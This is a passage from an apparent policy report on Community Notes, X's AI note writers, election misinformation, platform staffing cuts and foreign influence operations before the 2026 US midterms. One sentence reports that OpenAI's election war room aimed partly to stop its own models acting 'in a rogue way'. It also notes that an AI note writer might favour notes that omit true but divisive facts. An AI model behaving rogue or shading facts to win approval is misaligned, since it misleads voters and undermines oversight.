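After a first calculation, the real system drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time or who have written too many unhelpful notes. Then it recalculates the scores. In the 2022 data, these filters removed about half of the raters. They exclude careless and malicious people, but they could also exclude someone who is often right when most others are wrong.

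By 2025, X was running several versions of the model for different regions and topics (X, 2025). It also raised the threshold for a note above the 0.40 baseline if an unexpectedly large number of the users likely to support it marked it "incorrect".

A note's own score measures agreement, which is only indirect evidence of accuracy. For example, a note might accurately report that officials inspected a voting machine and found no vote switching. If one camp rejects the note because it distrusts election officials, the formula treats it like Note A, since it can't distinguish a partisan note from a true one that partisans dislike.

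Note A would stay in "needs more ratings" even if hundreds of people had rated it. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that this category includes both notes with too few raters and notes that X has blocked because their support came from one side. The label can therefore suggest that too few people have rated a note when the real obstacle is disagreement among raters.

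Wojcik and colleagues found evidence that the bridging method picks useful notes. In a December 2021 survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In a larger test in April 2022, the reduction for the bridging method was 26%. Republicans also rated the bridging method's notes as more helpful than those from the older methods, by about ten percentage points. These results support the choice of formula, but they cover only notes that scored well, so they can't show how many accurate notes the formula kept from the public.

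The 2022 model places everyone on a single line between two viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second dimension barely improved the model's predictions, but their data came from American users. The Oversight Board warns that a single line may misrepresent countries divided by religion, language or caste as well as politics. The Board added that Meta had given it no information suggesting that Meta's system works differently.

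After adjusting for raters' ideology, the model also gives careful and careless raters equal weight, according to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026). Someone who reads the source before rating a note has no more influence than someone who only glances at the note.

### AI note writers on X

Volunteers once wrote most of the notes that X shows, but in June 2026 a single AI system built by X's Community Notes team wrote 52% of them, the team reported that September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes that system, called the Community Writer, and the rules for all AI writers.

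X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Outside developers can submit their own AI writers, but X judges each one on its 50 most recent trial notes before contributors see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. Another model predicts whether raters would find the notes helpful. None of these tests establishes that a note is true. Writers that pass can submit up to 500 notes a day if their notes do well with raters. Human contributors still decide which notes appear.

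The Community Writer looks for posts where users have requested a note or asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether a claim is true. It estimates which posts are likely to earn a public note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and draft notes. Other models reject weak drafts, and one of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the source.

X trained one of the two versions on notes that contributors had found helpful. This training favors notes that people with different views will accept, which usually have neutral wording and good sources. In a disputed election, however, it could also favor notes that leave out true statements one side will reject.

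The deletion system makes this more likely. Once a note has three ratings, the software checks it every minute and deletes it if it seems unlikely to become public. This saves volunteers' time. But if the first few raters disagree about an accurate note on a disputed vote count, the software may delete it before anyone else can rate it.

AI writers have increased the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a public note in June, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people.

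R Street found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. For political notes, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, so the higher rates don't prove that AI writes better notes. A fair test would compare notes on the same posts.

Control of the AI writers is also more concentrated than it first appeared. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported in 2026 that half of X's notes were written by eight bots, which it said were run by a small group of hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts.

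X's team argues that users remain in charge because the company's note writer is subject to the same rules as everyone else's and its code is public. That argument is a good answer to the fear that X could publish whatever notes it likes, but a weaker one to the concern that X now drafts most of the corrections on its platform, since contributors can only approve notes that someone has proposed.

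DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several campaigns, built an AI bot that writes notes about American elections in response to requests, and she approves each note before submitting it. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker published the same facts elsewhere. Delays are likely to be worst on election day, when officials are too busy running the vote to answer every rumour online.

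R Street's data also suggest that notes depend on professionals. The sources that AI notes cited most often included the news agency Reuters and the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact. Community Notes may therefore be a poor substitute for professional fact-checking if fewer professionals do the original research. Meta's decision to stop funding fact-checkers in the United States could weaken notes on X as well as on Facebook.

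### Footnotes on TikTok and notes on YouTube

TikTok introduced its version, Footnotes, in the United States in 2025. Users write and rate the notes, and TikTok added them alongside its professional fact-checkers. YouTube began a smaller test in 2024, with notes from users it had invited.

In September 2026, Miller and colleagues still listed TikTok's Footnotes and YouTube's test among the systems inspired by Community Notes, but gave no figures for how many notes either one showed. Footnotes should count as an added election protection because TikTok did not replace fact-checking with it. YouTube's test is harder to count as one without evidence that many voters saw its notes.

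## How well Community Notes handles election falsehoods

In 2024, X did not publicly show most of the accurate notes that researchers found on election falsehoods, and the notes it did show usually appeared after most people had seen the post. It is harder to tell whether Meta's notes work better, because nearly all the research covers X, which lets anyone download its notes and ratings. Meta has released only a few totals. Meta built its system on X's algorithm, so notes on Facebook and Instagram may have similar problems, though the companies' users and products differ.

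### How many notes X shows

Meta's Oversight Board drew most of its evidence from X when it assessed notes in March 2026. It cited *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a study by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues of 1,614,743 notes that contributors wrote between 23 January 2021 and 23 January 2025. X published 8.3% of these proposed notes and left 87.7% in "needs more ratings". The notes cover every subject and 103 languages, so the percentages don't show how Community Notes handles elections specifically. X's public data also leave out deleted posts. Users often delete a post after a note appears on it, so the study probably missed some of the notes that worked.

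The 8.3% figure makes the system look worse than it is, because many notes were never candidates for publication. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* that X doesn't show notes arguing that a post is not misleading, however well they score. In a comment to the Oversight Board, the Jena Institute for Democracy and Civil Society reported that 55.5% of a sample of German notes contained opinions, jokes or remarks about other notes instead of fact-checks. Counting posts is fairer than counting notes, and Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever got a public one.

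Some notes disappear after X makes them public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, but 30.2% of the displayed notes later disappeared, so only about 7% of all proposed notes stayed up. Some removals were justified, since later ratings can expose a weak note, but others may have resulted from organised voting. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study for ISD, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) counted 24 occasions in 2024 when the influencer Jackson Hinkle asked followers to vote down notes on his posts. Half of those posts no longer have a visible note, though the researchers caution that they can't establish the cause in each case.

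Of the notes still marked "needs more ratings", 54% have fewer than the ten ratings that Miller and colleagues describe as the effective minimum for publication. More raters could get some of those published. The other 46% had enough ratings to qualify but still weren't published, so recruiting more people with the same disagreements would do little to help.

The shortage of raters has grown. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), contributors and AI writers, which draft notes but do not rate them, submitted 1.59 times as many notes on X in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings hardly changed.

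### Election claims on X in 2024

The Board reported that X never showed the accurate notes on 74% of misleading posts that had them. The figure comes from *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. The Center searched X's data for notes about elections written between 1 January and 25 August 2024. Among posts whose notes had more than 150 ratings in total, it identified 283 in English that made misleading claims about US elections or candidates. It counted a note as accurate if it explained what was wrong with the post, cited a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check. On 209 of the 283 posts, it found an accurate note that X was not showing.

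The true rate may be higher. X failed to show an accurate note on 209 of the 283 posts and displayed a public note on 20, but the Center doesn't explain what happened on the other 54. If those 54 had no accurate note and the 20 public notes were accurate, then 229 posts had an accurate note and X failed to show it on 91% of them. "Never shown" slightly overstates the evidence, because the Center recorded each note's status when it checked, and a note could have appeared earlier and then disappeared.

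The threshold of 150 ratings selected posts that people were already arguing over, so the 74% figure can't be applied to every false claim about an election. But the threshold also makes a lack of raters an unlikely explanation for most of the missing notes, because many contributors had looked at these posts and had not agreed.

The 209 posts had 2.2 billion views in total. Seventy-nine repeated the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, and 24 called voting systems unreliable. The 73 posts that accused Democrats of importing illegal voters drew half of the views. One post without a public note, a video with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, had 135 million views.

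ISD reached a similar result with a much smaller sample. De la Fuente and colleagues examined X's data from 19 March 2024 to 19 March 2025 and reviewed the 25 most-voted-on proposed notes about the 2024 election. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and consistent with X's standards, but X had published only two. The posts left without notes included selectively edited footage of Donald Trump and false claims about the 2020 result. The other 14 notes fell short of ISD's standards. This partly supports X's strict rule, because a lower threshold would have let some of them through.

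Mohammadi and colleagues found that contributors wrote more notes about politics and government than about any other subject, so lack of interest in politics doesn't explain the gap. The post with the most proposed notes in their data was Trump's mug shot, which he posted in August 2023 with the words "Election Interference, Never Surrender!" None of its 90 proposed notes became public. That may have been the right outcome, since the post was largely a slogan.

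De la Fuente and colleagues argue that this problem is hard to fix because people trust notes partly because they appear only when people with opposing views agree. That trust might fall if X published more notes on contested claims. The argument is plausible, but ISD did not test it by showing people more of these notes and measuring their reaction.

All of this election research predates X's AI note writers, which have increased the number of notes, so coverage of election falsehoods may have improved by the midterms. But the extra notes still needed agreement from people who usually disagree, which the 2024 notes failed to get.

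### How late the notes arrive

The Board also cited average delays of 26 hours and 65.7 hours, from two studies that measured from different starting points. Mohammadi and colleagues measured the 26 hours from when a note was written to when it reached "helpful" status. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.7 hours from when the post was published. It also reports 21.7 hours from when the note was written, which is close to the other study's figure.

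| Study of X | Notes from | Clock starts when | Average delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* | January 2021 to January 2025 | Someone writes the note | 26 hours | Not given |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | Someone writes the note | 21.7 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | The post appears | 65.7 hours | 15.3 hours |
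| De la Fuente and colleagues | March 2024 to March 2025 | The post appears | Not given | 15.6 hours |

The median delay is a better guide to a typical note than the average, because a few notes that arrive weeks late pull the average up. In both studies that measured the delay from when the post was published, the median was a little over 15 hours. If someone falsely reported at 8 a.m. on election day that a polling place had closed, a note with that delay would appear at about 11 p.m., after voting had ended.

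Mohammadi and colleagues' review of earlier research describes a study by Renault and colleagues in which notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time posts had reached 80% of their total audience. At that rate, a note that appears 26 hours after the post misses more than 80% of the audience, and even more if the 26 hours are counted from when the note was written. Another study in the review found that only 13.5% of the notes X eventually displayed had appeared by the time the post reached half of its total spread.

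The Center for Countering Digital Hate found the same pattern in its election sample. The 20 posts with public notes had 50 million views, but the notes had just under 4 million. In one of those posts, the activist Laura Loomer claimed that Joe Biden was having a "medical emergency" on Air Force One. Its note appeared nearly 16 hours later and got 661,100 views, about 3% of the post's 23.3 million.

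*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu et al., 2025), a study of about 30,000 notes on health claims, found that a median of 10.4 hours passed before anyone wrote the first note. Rating took another 7.2 hours. If election notes follow a similar pattern, AI writers could shorten the first, longer stage because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to notice the post. Rating would still be as slow as before, or slower if the number of drafts keeps growing faster than the number of raters.

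Community Notes did worst when events moved fast. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in autumn 2024. Only 10% had a public note, with a median delay of 46 hours. Of 50 posts that misidentified the man who shot at Trump in July 2024, just over 20% had a public note. These were small samples of posts that had already gone viral, but contributors face much the same problem on election night, when rumours multiply before officials have confirmed much.

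### What a note does once it appears

There is strong evidence that notes reduce engagement with misleading posts once people see them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that in randomised tests Twitter ran in 2022, users who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post. Renault and colleagues tracked real posts over time and found that after a note appeared, reposts fell by nearly half, and replies and quotes by more than 30%. X adds notes without removing posts or limiting their reach, so a post's author has little ground for calling this censorship.

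The later a note appears, the less it helps. As a rough calculation, a note that halves a post's remaining spread would prevent about 10% of the total if it appeared after 80% of the spread had happened, and 40% if it appeared after 20%. Publishing notes faster could therefore do more good than making them more persuasive.

De la Fuente and colleagues cite research in which users across the political spectrum found notes significantly more trustworthy than simple misinformation flags, mainly because a note explains what is wrong. This is good evidence that explanations build trust, but weaker evidence that voters prefer amateurs to professionals, because a professional's label that gave its reasons on the post itself might have earned much of the same trust.

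The same authors cite a study that found 97% of notes on vaccine misinformation to be correct. Other research in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that contributors often agree with professional fact-checkers when both judge the same post. The Oversight Board, however, pointed to studies in which crowds were less accurate than professionals. Contributors can also cite years of published research on vaccines, but for a claim about one county's election-night count, they may have no published evidence and only be able to call the county office. Notes may therefore be less accurate during election week than the 97% figure suggests.

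The review reports that moral outrage in replies rises 16% once a note appears, and that the effects on emotion are stronger for political posts. Notes may therefore leave readers better informed about a claim but angrier at the person who made it.

### What Meta has disclosed

In September 2025, Meta executive Guy Rosen announced that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes and that Meta had published 6% of them, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. That comes to about 900 public notes across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, five months after the company ended fact-checking in the United States.

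In the latest figures, from September 2026, Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta now counts more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July. He describes the 50,000 both as notes that contributors "produced" and as notes that Meta published. If contributors wrote 50,000 and Meta still published 6%, about 3,000 would be public, or roughly six a day since April 2025. If Meta published all 50,000, the rate would be closer to a hundred a day.

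The higher number is more likely, because Meta also says that the daily volume of notes is double that of its old American fact-checks. If there were only six notes a day, all its American partners together would have produced just three fact-checks a day. But even a hundred notes a day might include none that corrected an election falsehood. The 200 million viewers don't settle that question either, since a few notes on very popular posts could account for most of them.

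In September 2026, Indicator looked for notes on posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. It found corrective notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York City's mayoral election.

Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's and needs time. Meta's figure and Indicator's finding can both be true, because Meta counted how many posts get a note while Indicator checked whether particular posts got one. If fact-checkers would have labelled 100 posts today and contributors labelled 200, but only three posts were on both lists, Meta would have labelled twice as many posts and still left 97 of the fact-checkers'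 choices without a correction.

The small overlap is unsurprising because professionals look for claims that could do harm, while contributors write about whatever catches their attention. The algorithm then favours notes on subjects that don't divide people. De la Fuente and colleagues found that about half of some 27,000 public notes on X were about entertainment, lifestyle and other soft news. Indicator's result is also limited because AFP is one organisation, Instagram is one of Meta's three apps with notes, and contributors may have corrected the same claim on a different post. None of this explains why X did nearly seven times better on the same agency's fact-checks, although its longer history probably helps.

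### How the old fact-checks compare

Meta's "twice as many" also depends on whether it counted fact-checks or labelled posts under the old programme. Its announcement compared the volume of notes with fact-checks, but its spokesperson referred to labelled posts when speaking to Indicator. A single fact-check could put labels on thousands of copies of a post, so doubling the number of fact-checks is much easier than doubling the number of labelled posts.

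Mündges knows of no comparable American data from the old programme, but Meta reports its European figures under an EU code on disinformation. In 2025, Meta put fact-checking labels on 49.34 million items in the EU. Mündges compares this with the 50,000 American notes, a ratio of almost a thousand to one. The true gap is smaller because the EU has more people and its figure counts every labelled copy, while one American note can cover several copies. A fair comparison would need the number of American posts that carry a note, which Meta has not published.

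Meta's fact-checking programme did not catch most falsehoods in time. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite research in which professional fact-checkers took up to four days on average to address a new rumour, so a typical note on X arrives sooner than a typical fact-check did. The Oversight Board had found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts Meta put in their queues, partly for lack of staff and money.

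Meta's old fact-checking programme had the advantage of automatically labelling copies of material already checked, which suited elections because the same falsehoods often return. A 2020 video with a false caption about ballot fraud could have been labelled as soon as someone reposted it in 2024. When Meta ended the programme, American users lost much less protection against new rumours than against repeated ones.

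### The Oversight Board's opinion

Meta had asked the Oversight Board only how to decide where outside the United States it should not introduce notes. The Board answered in March 2026 that notes could support free expression and improve debate if they were fast and numerous enough and resisted manipulation. But it found that delays, the small number of published notes and their reliance on outside sources "raise serious doubts" about how well notes could deal with harmful misinformation.

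In its opinion, the Board wrote that it "has not evaluated the general effectiveness of community notes in the U.S." Meta gave it some figures in confidence, including the number of published notes and the average time to consensus, but not the detailed data needed for an evaluation. The Board therefore relied on studies of X and warned that their results might not apply to Meta's platforms. Critics can cite the opinion's reasoning about how notes work, but it does not show that notes had failed on Facebook.

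The Board advised caution about elections. It thought notes could help where the press is free and civic groups can work without fear. But it said Meta should not introduce notes before or during an election that faces serious risks if the company's own testing shows that its safeguards are too weak. It also wanted Meta to coordinate any launch before an election with its other measures, such as its election operations centres, because late notes might be inadequate by themselves. This advice concerned new countries, and Americans had already had notes for almost a year. The concern about delay applies equally to the United States, since a correction that appears after the polls close is too late to inform voters.

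Six months later, Meta began testing notes in Latin America and said it would move away from fact-checking there if they worked well. The Board's co-chairs responded with a *Statement on Meta's Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), urging Meta to release data on the American programme before expanding it and not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. Meta had told the Board that the two serve different purposes, yet it describes Community Notes as what it now uses "instead of relying on third-party fact-checking organizations".

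Meta told the Board that it ranks notes awaiting ratings by how recent they are and how many views the post has, regardless of whether the post is about politics, and that it has no way to mark a post as a priority. A note correcting a false closing time at a polling place would therefore rank below an equally recent note on a celebrity hoax with more views. Meta could move notes about voting procedures to the front of the queue while the polls are open, without altering the algorithm or deciding what is true.

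## Election teams, moderators and foreign influence campaigns

An election team's job includes deciding which false posts to deal with first. Meta, X and YouTube made their largest documented cuts to this kind of staff in 2022 and 2023, and Meta has since used AI for more of its moderation. Starting in 2025, the federal government also closed or shrank several offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns.

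### What an election team does

General moderators check posts from a queue against written rules, while an election team starts preparing months before the vote. It learns each state's deadlines and voting methods, finds out whom to call in election offices, and decides how to handle predictable problems. In autumn 2020, Twitter took two steps that moderators working through a queue could not have taken. According to Pitt Cyber, it strengthened the security of accounts belonging to candidates, officials and journalists, and decided in advance how to treat premature claims of victory.

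While people are voting, the team helps mainly by putting different specialists in touch with each other. Meta staffs its Election Operations Center with people from threat intelligence, data science, engineering, research, operations and legal teams. If a post claims that a polling place has run out of ballots, a data scientist can see how fast the post is spreading, someone in operations can ask the county whether the claim is true, and an engineer can slow the post's spread in the meantime.

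The election team keeps working after the polls close, because counting postal ballots can take days and losing candidates may dispute the result. It also reviews what went wrong. YouTube published a retrospective on the 2020 election in January 2021.

### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Most of the evidence that has a date comes from Pitt Cyber's tracker. Some of its entries give the date of the cut, and others give the date a Senate committee disclosed it.

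| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter | Cut 15% of its trust and safety team days before the midterms, including a leader on democracy and civil rights policy |
| January 2023 | Meta | Laid off more than 100 trust and safety staff and ended contracts for 200 moderators |
| June 2023 | Meta | A Senate committee reported that the company had laid off 80% of its staff working on elections |
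| June 2023 | YouTube | A Senate committee letter revealed that layoffs had left one global lead for misinformation policy |
| September 2023 | X | Cut half of its election integrity team, including its leaders |

Researchers who had prepared a report for New York University wrote in TIME in early 2024 that Meta built a 300-person election unit for 2020, later reduced it to about 60 people, and ended regular meetings between the unit's leaders and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The reduction matches the 80% figure in the other account, though the two accounts may share a source.

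Meta told the researchers that some former members of the election unit still helped with elections from their new posts and that top management stayed informed, so the loss of working capacity was probably smaller than 80%. But the unit still shrank much more than Meta as a whole, which had laid off about a quarter of its workforce by May 2023, so company-wide cuts explain only part of the unit's reduction.

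The figure of one half may be too low for X. Musk had fired about 6,000 people, or 80% of the company, by spring 2023. That September, he said of the election integrity unit, "Yeah, they're gone." A year later, ISD found no dedicated US election team at X.

YouTube's cut to a single policy lead may be less drastic than it sounds, because the number includes only people who write the rules on misinformation, not the reviewers and software that apply them. One person can maintain a rule for years if nothing changes, but an election produces new kinds of claims every week, and a single policy lead would have to judge them for every country where YouTube operates.

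TikTok had a dedicated team and no confirmed cuts when ISD checked in 2024, before the new joint venture took over the American app.

### Staffing and AI moderation in 2025 and 2026

Less staffing information is public after that. Pitt Cyber's last staffing entry dates from March 2024, when X gave the Senate Judiciary Committee figures for its trust and safety staff. Meta's plan for the midterms lists the departments that contribute to its operations center but not the number of people each sends, so outsiders cannot tell whether the unit still had about 60 people in 2026, or whether Meta had rebuilt it or cut it again.

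There is better evidence that software has taken over more of the content review. Twitter's head of trust and safety described a shift toward automated moderation as early as December 2022. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that the company was beginning to deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules, after testing them the previous year. Meta also planned to use AI to measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms.

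Meta's evidence that its enforcement is accurate is weaker than it looks, because the company measures wrongful removals as a share of everything posted rather than everything removed. It reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If users produced 200 billion items, that could mean almost 200 million wrongful removals. For part of late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

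Using AI to measure the results could also make the measurements less reliable. When Meta changed how it trained its human reviewers in late 2025, the measured share of Instagram views that included nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to the new way of labelling samples. Switching from human reviewers to AI could also change the figures even if what users see stays the same. If similar models both remove posts and check what is left, the check may miss the same posts that the first model missed.

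Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reported for Fortune on election day that Meta's platforms had imposed restrictions that autumn on the re-election campaign of Brazil's President Lula, a Senate candidate in Florida, and the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against Trump. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time, but it was still automating more of its moderation.

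These three cases show a harm that critics of weak moderation often leave out. A candidate who loses a page in the last weeks of a campaign can't make up the lost time. Three cases are too few to establish an error rate, and human moderators also make mistakes. But an election team that knows who is on the ballot could check candidates' accounts before a restriction takes effect, which would protect candidates without delaying the software's decisions on other accounts.

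In August, 19 members of Congress criticised Meta for the opposite failure, warning that the end of fact-checking and the growing reliance on AI could leave voters exposed to deepfakes and disinformation, according to IANS's *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards* (2026). Both complaints can be right. Software is good at recognising copies and familiar kinds of abuse, but someone still has to ask the county whether a claim that it has run out of ballots is true.

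### What Meta kept

In response to such criticism, Meta says it still runs its Election Operations Center and has spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the last decade.

The centre has operated less continuously than that suggests. According to Pitt Cyber, The New York Times reported in September 2024 that Meta had no "war room" for that year's presidential election. Both accounts could be accurate if Meta once had a large permanent unit but now gathers staff from other departments for a few weeks. That arrangement can still work on election day, but it leaves fewer people to prepare in the months before.

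The $30 billion figure shows that Meta has spent heavily, but not whether its election spending rose or fell. It is a ten-year running total for all safety and security work, so it would not go down even if election spending did. The average is about $3 billion a year. Even if each of the 240 people who left the election unit had cost $500,000 a year, the saving would be $120 million, or 4% of the yearly average. Meta could therefore have dismantled most of the unit without a noticeable change in the total.

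### The war rooms of the AI companies

As the platforms' election teams became smaller or less visible, AI companies were setting up their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened one in late October and gave it the same name as Meta's. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reported that the team would stay active until officials had counted all the votes. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said it would help users find reliable voting information and combat misuse of the company's tools. ChatGPT drew on Democracy Works, a voting information group, and used The Associated Press's calls for results.

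According to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, OpenAI's effort also included preventing its own models from acting in a rogue way. No platform had this concern in 2020.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took similar steps. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), published in April, describes how the company tests whether Claude answers political questions accurately and impartially. Newton (2026) called the approach an "old playbook" in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*. The description is fair, because Facebook had used the approach since 2018.

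These teams help, but they can't replace the platforms' own teams. OpenAI can see that someone is asking ChatGPT for 50 versions of a false post about voting machines, but it can't see how many people read those posts on Facebook or take them down. It also can't see campaigns that use another company's model or no AI at all.

### How a platform finds and removes a foreign network

Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour targets networks of accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them, whatever opinions the accounts express. An American may post that Congress should stop arming Ukraine, and so may a Russian using a real name. But if a team in St Petersburg runs 40 accounts that pretend to be voters in Ohio, Meta can remove all of them even if every post is lawful and true.

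An investigation starts with a lead, which may be a tip from a government, a researcher or another company, or a technical signal from the platform's own systems. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, gives two examples in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026): social media companies look for coordinated activity by bots, and AI companies watch for software connections that produce unusually large amounts of text. Meta's investigators also found a network in Romania by searching for suspected coordination in the region, according to the company's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025).

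Investigators then work outward from the first suspicious accounts to find the rest. Shared devices, internet addresses, phone numbers or payment details are strong evidence, while matching posting times or reused images are weaker. Identifying the roles within a network can also help. Meta found that in one Iranian operation in 2025, "creators", such as invented political scientists, wrote the posts and "amplifiers" spread them. Removing only the amplifiers would have left the writers free to recruit more amplifiers.

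Attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts, is the hardest step, and a platform can remove a network long before it can name the sponsor. Evidence that the operators log in from a certain country does not prove that its government pays them, and intermediaries make attribution harder still. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes Russian operations that used freelance social media managers who did not know whom they were working for. These were real people who were honest about everything except the client. In the same report, Meta updated the attribution of a long-running campaign known as Endless Mayfly, tying it to an Iranian organisation, the International Union of Virtual Media.

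The company usually takes down the whole network at once, so operators can't use surviving accounts to warn each other and rebuild. The campaign may still continue on other platforms. The Romanian network, for example, was also active on YouTube, X and TikTok. Companies therefore share indicators, such as web addresses and account names, that others can use to search their own services.

The last step is a public report, which helps researchers and smaller platforms recognise the same operators when they return. Meta used to publish its threat reports quarterly but moved to two a year in 2026.

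### Foreign campaigns in 2026

Meta published its first threat report of the year on 11 March and its second on 27 August. It still ranked Russia, Iran and China as the three leading sources of foreign influence. The networks it described in March mostly targeted audiences outside the United States. A Russian network targeted sub-Saharan Africa, a Chinese one targeted Taiwan, and an Iranian one targeted Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany. The exception, a two-tier Iranian operation, began targeting English speakers in summer 2025 with criticism of Israel and American foreign policy. Meta removed it in the last quarter of that year, before it built a real audience.

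The August report covered a network that had progressed further. According to *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, a summary by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Some of those followers may have been fake, and real followers did not necessarily believe the posts. The group also called the network "regime-linked", a stronger claim than its statement that the operators were based in Iran.

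Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also has chapters on AI-enabled influence operations and on changes in Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for copying the websites of real news organisations. Doppelganger has survived takedowns, which interrupt operations more often than they end them.

Meta's February count of 200 networks removed since 2017 averages about 22 a year. It is good evidence that the company kept doing this work after it cut its election unit. But it doesn't measure how well the work is going, because a rise in removals could mean better detection or more campaigns, and nobody can count the networks Meta missed. The networks can also differ greatly in size, since one might have 35 accounts and another several thousand.

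The other platforms have done some of the same work, but the examples with dates are older. X suspended nearly 1,000 fake Russian accounts in July 2024, and YouTube banned the channel of Tenet Media, an American company with Russian ties, that September. In April 2023, X, then called Twitter, had removed its labels from state media accounts, so readers could no longer tell at a glance that a government funded the outlet.

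*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), a Bloomberg story from October, gives the fullest account of the three countries' efforts, based on unnamed people familiar with US intelligence. Russia was the most aggressive and tried to discredit members of Congress who had supported Ukraine. China-backed campaigns focused on particular races that mattered to US-China relations. Iran tried to weaken faith in the electoral system as a whole. The sources had seen no evidence that foreign actors were targeting voting infrastructure or trying to change vote counts.

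Officials worried that these countries would use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, as they had elsewhere, but it was unclear whether they were doing so. The best-documented cases had other main targets. OpenAI reported in October that a Russian operation had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank, which worked to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to write under the names of seven invented reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. The stories were mostly about the Iran war, though some touched on US politics.

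That Iranian campaign also shows a limit of the platforms' approach. Once a legitimate outlet publishes a planted article, ordinary readers may share it from genuine accounts, and a search for fake accounts would miss those shares. Propaganda can also reach people without social media. Drozdiak cites tests by CASM Technology, a research company, in which chatbots presented falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

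None of this shows that foreign campaigns changed any votes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* points out that too many things affect how people vote for anyone to isolate the effect of one operation.

### What the government cut

The federal government began scaling back its work against foreign influence before Trump returned to office. In December 2024, Congress let funding lapse for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, according to Lawfare. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration cuts teams that fight foreign election interference*. In April, the administration closed a small State Department office that monitored foreign disinformation, Defense One reported in *Shuttering of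 State office leaves US largely defenseless against foreign influence warfare* (2025).

That August, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was dismantling the Foreign Malign Influence Center. According to Just Security, the center had publicly explained in 2024 which candidates foreign countries favoured, and had described Iran's efforts against Trump. Her office had already shed more than 500 people, about 30% of its staff.

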